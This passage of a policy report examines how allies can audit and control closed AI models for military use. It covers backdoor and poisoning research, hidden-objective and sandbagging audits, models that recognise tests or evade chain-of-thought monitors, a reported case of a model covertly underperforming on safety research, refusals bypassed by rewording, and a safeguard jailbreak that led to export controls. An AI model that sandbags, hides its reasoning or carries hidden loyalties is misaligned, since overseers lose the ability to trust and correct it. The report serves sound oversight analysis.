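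The attacker must also get an altered input to the model. A supplier that hosts the service can do this easily. With a sealed local deployment, the supplier state would have to place the trigger in something the partner's staff will feed to the model, such as an image or an intercepted message. The partner can make the attack harder by rewording documents or adding slight noise to images before the model processes them. Goldwasser and colleagues show that noise works if it is larger than the attacker's change, but an attacker who knows the amount in advance can design around it. Further training is not a reliable fix, because they also show how to build a network that ordinary training methods leave unchanged.

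A trigger that is an ordinary place name has no such mathematical protection, and a tester who asks enough questions about that place may find it. The theorem describes what a skilled and well-prepared attacker could do, but testing can still reveal many easier forms of sabotage.

Proofs of training could close part of the gap, but only if they also cover the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply these numbers, or that several parties generate them jointly so that one honest party is enough. An ally could do this for a future model, but not for one that already exists. For now, the ally can limit the damage by using the model mainly for work that people or other software can easily check, such as fixing software flaws, and less for work that is hard to check, such as judging an enemy's intentions.

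The defender's prospects are better if the attacker can tamper only with training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that planting a backdoor through labelled examples amounts to teaching the model a rule. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule. An attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could recover every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

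The defender still has to find examples of the trigger, which the weights alone do not provide. The proof also does not cover an attacker who sets the weights or the random numbers directly, as a supplier can. It therefore offers more reassurance against a foreign spy who slips poisoned text into the training data than against the supplier.

### Experiments with planted objectives

Researchers have measured how well auditors do against less sophisticated sabotage. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a team led by Anthropic researchers gave a model a secret aim. They first taught it about supposed flaws in the software that scores models during training, then trained it to exploit some of them. One supposed flaw was that the software gave recipes higher scores if they included chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. It also exploited flaws it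 had been taught about but not trained to exploit.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about its hidden objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send queries and did not find it. This result is consistent with the argument for inside access, but one team is a very small sample, and that team lacked the training data as well as the weights. Some of the successful work involved searching the data, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether access to the weights or to the data made the difference.

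Later experiments replaced the human auditors with AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic reported that a single agent found the same hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests something closer to what an ally would fear. It contains 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and the models do not reveal these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent investigated the models with various sets of tools. Tools that look inside a model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially when other models wrote varied prompts for it to try. How easily the agent found a behaviour also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted it.

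Inside access therefore does not guarantee a better audit, and a partner with black-box access can find some hidden loyalties. But the partner cannot calculate its chance of finding a real one, because the researchers in these experiments knew what they had planted and used no cryptographic trigger. A hostile state could also test its sabotage against the published methods before delivering the model.

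Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to detect from outside. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team led by the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, some of which did worse on purpose under certain conditions. The auditors could not reliably tell which ones. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Further training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance, but it sometimes also improved honest models, causing false alarms. To run this test, the partner needs permission to fine-tune the model but does not need to hold the weights.

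### Models that recognise a test

The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that when it reran its July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but wrote more often that they were being tested. An auditor who sees only the models' behaviour cannot tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better conduct and how much from recognising the test.

GPT-6 Astra raises the same difficulty. Transformer reports that the model mentioned being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this weakened its tests. A partner would usually be worse placed than Apollo. Hurel and colleagues classify access to the raw chain of thought as grey-box, so a black-box tester might see only the final answer.

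Even the raw chain of thought is a less dependable guide than it was. In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI said that Astra could evade the systems that monitor its chain of thought. The evidence came largely from tests in which researchers told it to do so. In some of these tests, it avoided detection by deliberately underperforming, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. In the model's system card, which describes its safety testing, OpenAI calls for auditing techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

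It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real environment for a test. Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic scanned its records for similar cases and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A military that tells a model it is in an exercise needs to be sure that this is true.

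### Doing worse without saying so

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a case in GPT-6 Astra, a model the company had already released. Staff had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. On matched coding tasks, Astra then completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research and about 16 per cent when it framed the work as research into new capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

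OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but the company did not find the exact cause. Nobody had planted a secret loyalty in the model. An ally's worry is that a model might do slightly worse work for one government than for another, whether or not anyone intended it.

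The ally can borrow OpenAI's design, which needs only black-box access. It would prepare matched tasks, present half of them as work for its own forces and half as work for the supplier state's, and compare the results. The number of graded items in each half needed to detect a gap as large as OpenAI's is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84) / (0.16 − 0.10)² ≈ 490.

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, if the items are independent. A ministry could manage that many items. The comparison would miss a model that does worse only on a few decisive tasks, or one that responds to the customer's real identity, given in hidden instructions, instead of the label on the task.

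Suppliers' own assurances do not make up for the limits of this testing. In October 2026 METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because METR's judgement depends mainly on limited capabilities, it offers less reassurance about more capable models.

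METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An ally that relied on the published report alone would have formed too favourable a view, so allies should ask for internal test results and incident records as well as the chance to send queries.

### What more access would put at risk

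Hurel and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts. The report's central matrix rates most combinations of access type and security risk as high, medium or low, across seven risks. A high rating means the access is a primary route for the attack, and a low one means it contributes only indirectly. The report's summary gives the number of access types as six, but the matrix divides them into eight rows. The table gives the ratings for four of the risks.

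| What the tester can reach | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | Not rated | Low |
| Internal workings, read only | High | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Internal workings, with power to change them | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Settings and hidden instructions | Not rated | Not rated | Low | Medium |
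| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | High |
| Connected tools | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

The other three risks are attempts to get round the safeguards, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. Connected tools are rated high-risk for continued access. Queries are rated high-risk for attempts to get round the safeguards, so even black-box access needs protection.

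Access to a model's internal workings and training data is the most useful for finding a hidden loyalty, but it is also among the most dangerous to grant. Reading the internal workings carries a high risk of theft, and the training data could help a rival build a similar model. These risk ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and Google supported the project. The ratings apply to evaluation companies and independent researchers, and a partner government would be a different kind of tester. It has little reason to tamper with a model it depends on, but a contract is harder to enforce against a state than against a company.

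### Letting the tests in and only the results out

Hurel and colleagues recommend trusted execution environments, rooms from which testers can export nothing, session logs and logins that expire automatically. With controls like these, a partner could examine the weights without receiving them. Casper and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Auditors can work at the developer's site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors do at nuclear facilities, or they can send their tests to run on the developer's machines. An arrangement for allies could combine these ideas with the sealed, encrypted testing of the Cambridge prototype:

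1. The supplier gives the partner a mock model, on which the partner's staff develop and debug their tests.
2. Both sides agree on the test program and on the form of the results.
3. The program runs in a sealed environment on weights that match the supplier's published commitment. It may read activations, calculate gradients and fine-tune a temporary copy.
4. The environment releases only the agreed results, such as scores and a short list of failures.
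5. It then deletes the temporary copy and the partner's questions.

Very little information needs to leave the supplier's systems. A report of a thousand numbers at four bytes each takes up 4 kilobytes, so it would take 700 million such reports to carry out the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights. Even small reports can reveal too much, though. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights may be harmless to share, while certain results calculated from weights and activations could allow an outsider to reconstruct much more. The supplier therefore needs a right to object to particular requests. If it also ruled on its own objections, it could block a test that would expose a fault, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for adjudicating them.

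## Who controls how the model is used in military operations

A ship that has lost its connection can't use the model, even if the model has passed every test, and the model may refuse a request in the middle of an operation. If a partner had its own copy of the weights, its engineers could deal with such problems. The first of the six premises is that the partner doesn't need a copy, because use alone gives it what it wants from the model. Whether this is true depends on what engineers can do with the weights and how much of that the partner can get in other ways.

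### Four things a copy of the weights allows

| Need | Contract for a hosted service | Sealed local deployment | Smaller separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running without a connection | No | On a base or a large ship, but not on a small drone | Yes |
| Training on secret data | Only if the supplier's machines receive the data | Yes, if the sealed software allows training | Yes |
| Removing refusals | If the supplier agrees to serve such a version | If the supplier delivers such a version | Yes, if the partner holds its weights |
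| Freezing a version | As a promise that the partner has to check | Yes | Yes |

A warship that has switched off its radios to avoid detection cannot reach a remotely hosted model, whatever the contract guarantees. A large ship could carry the model in a sealed machine, but the biggest models need a full rack of accelerators, which draws more than a hundred kilowatts. The supplier would also have to accept that an enemy might capture the ship with the weights on board. A small drone has neither the space nor the power for such a machine, and it may well come down where the enemy can collect it, so it needs a small model that the partner can accept losing. The supplier could license the partner to distil one from the large model, which ordinary commercial terms usually forbid.

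Partners often don't need to train a model on secret data, because they can include the relevant documents in the query. For cases where they do, *Securing the Black Box* (Vasile) proposes that allies combine confidential computing with federated learning, in which each participant trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting weight changes. Federated learning normally requires a copy of the model at every site, so a supplier would accept it only if those copies stayed inside sealed hardware. The software sealed inside would also have to check that the retrained model had kept its safeguards before releasing it for use.

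A smaller model that the partner owns meets all four needs but is less capable. Robert Dees, a retired American general, thinks this trade-off is worthwhile. In *A retired general's warning* (2026), he argues that renting closed models gives private companies a veto over military operations, and he wants open models that the United States and its closest allies can control and audit. Such models would suit drones and routine work but would not give an ally the most advanced capabilities.

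A model's usefulness depends partly on the form of access. An American official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that they could get as much done in twenty minutes with a private Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The military's AI platform did not let the official build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one person's impression, but a partner that negotiates only for chat access may get a small part of what the model can do.

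### Version pinning

Version pinning is a promise that the model served will not change without notice or consent. It has to cover the whole service, because a change to the hidden instructions or filters alone can make the model refuse requests it used to accept or make new kinds of mistakes. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) recommends that contracts require suppliers to disclose material changes in a model's capability or accuracy. A partner would also want a notice period, the right to keep the old version for a fixed time, and the right to return to it if the new one fails the partner's tests. If the supplier made a new commitment for every version, the partner could check that the supplier had kept its promise.

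Pinning has drawbacks for both sides. The supplier has to reserve machines for an old model, and the partner keeps that model's known flaws. The contract could allow urgent security fixes without prior consent, if the supplier reports each one and the partner can test it afterwards. A pinned model also becomes outdated. If a supplier releases a version every three months and the partner's tests take six weeks, the version in operational use is always between six weeks and four and a half months old.

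The partner must eventually return to the supplier for a newer model, and the supplier may then offer different terms. The American government raised this problem in its dispute with Anthropic. At a hearing in May 2026, its lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

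American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through the software company Palantir. They later received a version called Claude Gov, with different safeguards and fewer restrictions. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not consider Claude safe for either, but agreed to the rest.

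According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days on 24 February 2026 to drop the exceptions. He threatened to shut it out of defence work and raised the possibility of compelling it to provide Claude under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, the first time an American company had received that label.

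The order also records Anthropic's testimony that it could not access, alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's classified systems, which the government did not dispute. The Pentagon therefore already had much of what an ally would want from a sealed local deployment, including a version that stayed fixed. It still came into conflict with Anthropic, because the limits were in the contract and in the model's training, and neither depends on remote control of the model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

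The courts have since disagreed. In August the California court set aside one designation, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that a company "manipulates" a product under the relevant law when it trains a model not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that under this reading the company's motive does not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". They still thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse necessary work.

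On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

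The two sides still describe the limits differently. In a television interview on 20 November, carried by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The California order mentions only the two exceptions, and Anthropic has said that the military used Claude for operational planning. An ally should therefore have phrases such as "autonomous warfare" defined in detail, with examples, before anyone signs.

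### How long it took to change supplier

Hegseth had allowed six months to replace Claude, but the Pentagon did not announce that it had finished until October, more than seven months after his order. Michael told reporters in September that Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved to other models months earlier. But people familiar with the work told the BBC that Maven still used Claude until shortly before the October announcement, including for operations against Iran. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, who took the delay as a sign that such models are "not just plug and play". Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake.

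The Pentagon still faces suppliers' limits after changing supplier. OpenAI, one of the replacements, says its contracts also exclude mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

An ally would be in a weaker position than the Pentagon because it cannot threaten an American company with the Defense Production Act. Gupta points out that a foreign military also lacks the legal recourse that Anthropic had. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a warning from seventeen former officials that AI companies cannot keep their safety commitments if they can be blacklisted for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes. If companies give in to this pressure,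 they may loosen their safeguards only for the Pentagon and leave allied customers with a more restrictive model. An ally that expects to fight alongside American forces should ask for the same limits on use that those forces have.

### Decision sovereignty

The dispute prompted a proposal for keeping control over military decisions while renting the model. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, define decision sovereignty as a state's authority over six parts of a decision that AI supports:

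- **policy**, meaning which outputs may inform which actions;
- **routing**, meaning which model or person receives a task;
- **versions**, including when to upgrade and when to go back;
- **constraints**, meaning what the system refuses and when it must consult someone senior;
- **audit**, meaning the logs and the record of where information came from;
- **action**, meaning final approval, above all where force is involved.

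A person can approve every strike and still lack this authority if a foreign company decides which options appear on the screen. Wei and Shu also describe a slower effect, in which staff get used to what a dominant model will and won't do and start to plan around it.

Their design puts the rented model inside a system that the state owns. It has six layers:

1. An input layer records where each piece of information came from and how reliable it is.
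2. One or more replaceable models analyse the information and suggest options.
3. A state-controlled layer chooses the model for each task, converts the answers to a common format and picks a fallback if one fails.
4. A review layer applies the state's own rules and sends difficult cases to people.
5. An authorisation layer prevents any consequential action until a designated person approves it.
6. An audit layer logs the model, version, prompt, rules and human decisions, so that the state can investigate mistakes and return to an earlier version.

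Under this design, allies could agree on common formats for logs, rules and approvals, and each use a model from a different supplier. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

These requirements are sensible, but nobody has shown that they work. Wei and Shu present no experiment or field trial, and they withhold the internal workings of their system, the Energetic Paradigm, as trade secrets. Shu is affiliated with an institute named after the system. The closest thing to a field test is the Pentagon's change of supplier, which took more than seven months even though the Pentagon was rich and had several American companies competing for its business. A common format would have saved some of that time, but the Pentagon would still have had to test the new models and retrain staff.

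The design also gives a partner less control over some parts of the system than others. The partner can control policy, routing and final approval with any model, because these apply before a query leaves its system or after an answer arrives. It can also log everything it sends and receives. A state-owned layer can block or redirect an answer, but it cannot produce one that the model has refused to give or stop a supplier from changing a hosted model. To control versions and refusals, the partner needs contract terms or a second model. If every adequate second model comes from the same supplier state, being able to switch models protects the partner from a company's policy but not from that government's.

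### A refusal in the middle of an operation

Suppose a partner's naval staff is guiding a supply convoy past a hostile coast, and the convoy will come within range of enemy missiles at 04:00. At 02:10, an officer asks a hosted model to compare three ways of disabling the radar that directs the missiles, and the model refuses.

The refusal could have several causes, and the officer may see the same polite message for all of them.

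| Cause of the refusal | Who can lift it | Before 04:00? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in the partner's own review layer | The partner's duty commander | Yes, in minutes |
| The supplier's hidden instructions or filters | The supplier | If someone with authority is on call |
| The model's training | The supplier, by serving another version | Only if that version already exists |
| A restriction ordered by the supplier state | That government | Only with a quick political decision |

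If the model refuses a request, the officer can reword it, send it to another model or work out the options with colleagues. The duty commander can change the partner's own rules. Only the commander responsible for the operation can order the attack, whatever the model's output, so a refusal removes a source of advice but doesn't change who decides. Losing that advice is tolerable if the staff can still plan without the model, but serious if they have stopped practising.

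Calling the supplier may restore the service, but it tells a foreign company about an attack two hours in advance. The company's duty manager would also have to decide whether to grant an exception with very little information, and might want to consult lawyers or the supplier state first. Michael objected to this kind of call, and an allied commander would have even more reason to object.

Rewording a refused request might work. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that the evaluation company Vals tested leading models on simulated targeting tasks and found that refusals were rare and that a different framing often overcame them. Refusals therefore provide weak protection against misuse. They also make planning difficult, because an officer cannot predict which wording will fail during an operation, and if the officer gets around a refusal,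 the partner may breach the terms of service and lose its account.

The supplier and partner can settle most questions of control before an operation. The contract can list permitted military tasks and require each refusal to carry a code that identifies its cause. The partner can test the agreed version of the model on each task. The supplier could also build in an emergency setting that the partner's commander can switch on without the supplier's approval, with a sealed record for both sides to review afterwards. The supplier would give up its veto during the operation, but it could object later and refuse to renew the contract if the partner had abused the setting. It could still exclude a few uses entirely. The partner would know these in advance and could assign them to people or another model.

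### Fighter aircraft without source code

Allies already depend on weapons whose inner workings they cannot see. *Access denied?* (Hunt, 2025) reports that countries flying the American F-35 have no deep access to its core software, which remains with its maker, Lockheed Martin. Even BAE Systems, a British company that makes parts of the aircraft, knows how its parts connect but not what happens behind the panel. The United States also controls the worldwide spare-parts system. The code is withheld for much the same reason as model weights, because a stolen copy would show Russia or China the aircraft's strengths and weaknesses.

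These countries can fly their own missions, and some prepare their own mission data, the files the aircraft uses to recognise radars it may encounter. Britain and Australia have shared a laboratory for this at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and Norway and Italy have shared another. These countries cannot rewrite the software that reads the files or make deep changes to suit local needs. Israel is the exception because Lockheed opened some of the system to it, within limits. Hunt writes that no other customer expects the same favour.

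India bought the French Rafale on somewhat different terms. According to Gupta, France withheld the source code for the radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French authorisation for any substantive change, including adding its own weapons. Hunt considers France comparatively generous, because it let India replace some French equipment with Israeli equivalents, and Dassault, the aircraft's manufacturer, opened "some black boxes". Both accounts can be right, since a supplier may approve many of the changes a customer requests while still requiring authorisation for them.

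AI access could follow the example of the mission-data laboratories. The supplier would keep the weights, and the partner would prepare the documents, tests and perhaps a small trained add-on to adapt the model to its own terrain and equipment. Two or more allies could share the cost of such a laboratory, and the training would take place in sealed hardware.

In other respects an F-35 gives its owner more control than a hosted model would. The aircraft is kept in the owner's hangar and doesn't need the manufacturer's computers for each flight. Its software stays the same until somebody installs an update, and doesn't block a mission because of the mission's purpose. A sealed local deployment with a pinned version is the closest AI equivalent. The precedents also show that allies may accept a supplier's terms without being content with them. Britain, Italy and Japan all fly the F-35, and they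 are now developing a fighter together on the principle that each may modify it freely.

### Reviewing a weapon from the outside

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Because this duty falls on the acquiring state, a partner cannot simply adopt the supplier state's conclusion. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

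A model that picks targets for a drone is clearly part of a weapon, and a model that finds flaws in the partner's own software hardly counts as one. Planning software that ranks targets for a human commander is harder to classify, but a cautious ministry would review it because its suggestions may determine whom the commander attacks.

The article doesn't specify what evidence a review requires or mention source code. Britain, Italy, Norway and Australia are bound by it and fly the F-35, so they evidently think a state can meet the duty without the aircraft's full source code. But engineers write an aircraft's software to a specification and can explain the purpose of each part. Nobody can explain the purpose of each of a model's billions of weights, so a review of an AI model has to rely more heavily on tests.

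Queries can supply much of this evidence, because a legal review mainly concerns a weapon's expected use, not every conceivable misuse. In the Vals tests, the worst-performing model marked a primary school in satellite images as a military target in 69 per cent of trials. Any weapons reviewer would want to know that, and the testers found it without the weights. Anthropic, which developed the model, called the results unacceptable and said that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

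Establishing a low error rate takes far more testing than establishing a high one. By the rule used earlier for random checks, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a model misidentifies fewer than one target in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent scenarios without an error, all of them realistic and with an agreed correct answer. Version pinning is close to a legal necessity for this purpose, because every update needs fresh tests. If the supplier changed the model monthly, the partner would have to run 360,000 scenarios a year or use a weapon it hadn't reviewed.

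Black-box access can be enough for a planning tool if a person has time to check its suggestions and the partner has a pinned version, its own test results and the supplier's records of training and known failures. It is probably not enough for a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Nobody would be there to catch a rare error, so the reviewer would need to understand the conditions that cause such errors. This would require testing the model's internal workings, which a supplier could allow in a sealed environment. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms both exclude such weapons, so a partner that wanted one would have to build it on another model.

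## Access that can be withdrawn or degraded

The fifth premise of the case for access is that the service will be available when the partner needs it, even during a crisis or a dispute between the two governments. But a partner that has pinned a model's version, tested it and agreed on every permitted use can still lose the service in an afternoon. Two events in 2026 tested the premise. In June, the American government made Anthropic cut off all foreign users of its best models, including allies. In October, somebody restricted the American satellite links that Ukraine's army uses to fly drones, without telling Ukraine.

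### Three ways to lose a service

A supplier can openly withdraw a service or move the partner to a weaker tier. It can also degrade the service and let the partner believe that nothing has changed.

| Form of loss | What checks can reveal | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Open withdrawal | Nothing the partner doesn't already know | A copy that runs without the supplier's consent |
| Announced lower tier | Whether the partner gets the tier it was promised, but not whether others get a better one | An alternative good enough to let the partner refuse the terms |
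| Silent degradation | A changed model, setting or hidden instruction, if the supplier has committed to it; a slower service, by timing it | A sealed machine whose software stays fixed |

Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, passes some requests to an older, less capable model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user when it does. This happens when its filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like distillation. At launch it affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Without the notice, the same routing would be model substitution. A supplier state could order the company to route one country's requests this way and forbid it to disclose the change.

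The proofs described earlier would expose such an order, because the weights of Opus 4.8 don't match a commitment to Fable 5. They would not expose slower service or a lower limit on requests, since every answer would still come from the right weights. The partner can measure speed and request limits on its own, but may struggle to tell a deliberate slowdown from a busy data centre.

Checks can't keep a service running, but they can help the partner notice if the supplier state degrades it. A supplier that expects the partner to notice has less to gain from degrading the service secretly, and a partner that notices can switch to a backup before it acts on a bad answer.

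### Eighteen days in June

In early April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme that gave about fifty organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those given access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

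On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials sixty days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test to decide which models qualified. Developers could let the government use a qualifying model for up to thirty days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order doesn't define "trusted partners", but an ally that counted as one could get a model up to a month after Washington. The section on these models explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

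Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and was available only to Glasswing partners, as an upgrade from Mythos Preview. Some accounts merge access to Mythos Preview with the later upgrade. For instance, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write in *Access is Not Safety* that ENISA and NATO received Mythos 5 on 2 June, a week before its release.

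At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to immediately suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the suspension a day later, perhaps because the order arrived just before midnight in Brussels. According to Lawfare, the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model. The Biden administration's rule on weights never took full effect.

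On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some "trusted partners", all American. That date comes from Anthropic's own timeline, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, by the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, gives 30 June instead. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, so sources give both dates for the end of the affair.

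Public accounts do not show when, or whether, ENISA and NATO regained access to Mythos 5. On 1 July, a European Commission spokesman said the EU was still seeking access to Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The order named only the two new models, so an organisation still using Mythos Preview should have been able to keep it.

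### The reason for the order and the response

The Commerce Department's letter, quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, referred to technologies "essential to the national security of the United States" but gave no details of the threat. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

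Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the technique narrow and argues that the same standard would stop essentially all new releases in the industry. The company later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

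To end the dispute, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026). When foreign customers regained access to Fable 5, it refused more requests than before, on terms that Washington and the company had settled between themselves. If an ally's access agreement had guaranteed the earlier version, including its filters, the change would have breached it.

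Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight". More than a hundred senior American and allied cybersecurity experts asked Washington to lift the controls. The Chinese competitor Z.ai released an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) the next day and advertised that no border could restrict it. Another competitor, Japan's Sakana, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The German Marshall Fund nevertheless found that trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists remained strong after years of joint operations.

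### Different models for different countries

The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, and access remains unequal. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that each country will eventually get its own version of American AI. Close allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia would negotiate for better models, shorter delays and firmer guarantees. Other partners would receive more limited versions, with closer monitoring and less notice before losing access. Washington has long sold allies less advanced weapons than it keeps for itself, but the supplier of a hosted model can keep changing it after the sale.

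This is a forecast. The June order did not distinguish between Britain and China, so a published system of tiers might treat close allies better than the order did. Each ally would at least know which tier it was in.

Sorting countries into tiers can also drive some of them away. The Biden administration's 2025 rule did this, and the American think tank CSIS warned in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that countries in the middle tier had an incentive to turn to open models. CSIS thought they were more likely to move gradually out of American control than to break away openly.

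### A speed limit in the middle of a war

Starlink, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, provides internet connections through thousands of small satellites. Ukraine receives Starshield, the military version, under American government contracts and uses it to steer medium-range strike drones and the interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered drones.

On the night of 13–14 October 2026, Starlink terminals in Ukraine began to lose their connection when they moved faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. Sources in Ukraine's defence ministry told Babel, a Ukrainian news outlet, that nobody had warned them and that some units lost the link at 72 kilometres an hour. Drones already in the air drifted until they crashed. Trump said on 22 October that the problem was over, but a European official said the next day that it was not, according to Meduza's *Starlink speed restrictions remain in place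 in Ukraine despite Trump’s claim* (2026). On 24 October, the terminals could again stay connected while moving at full speed.

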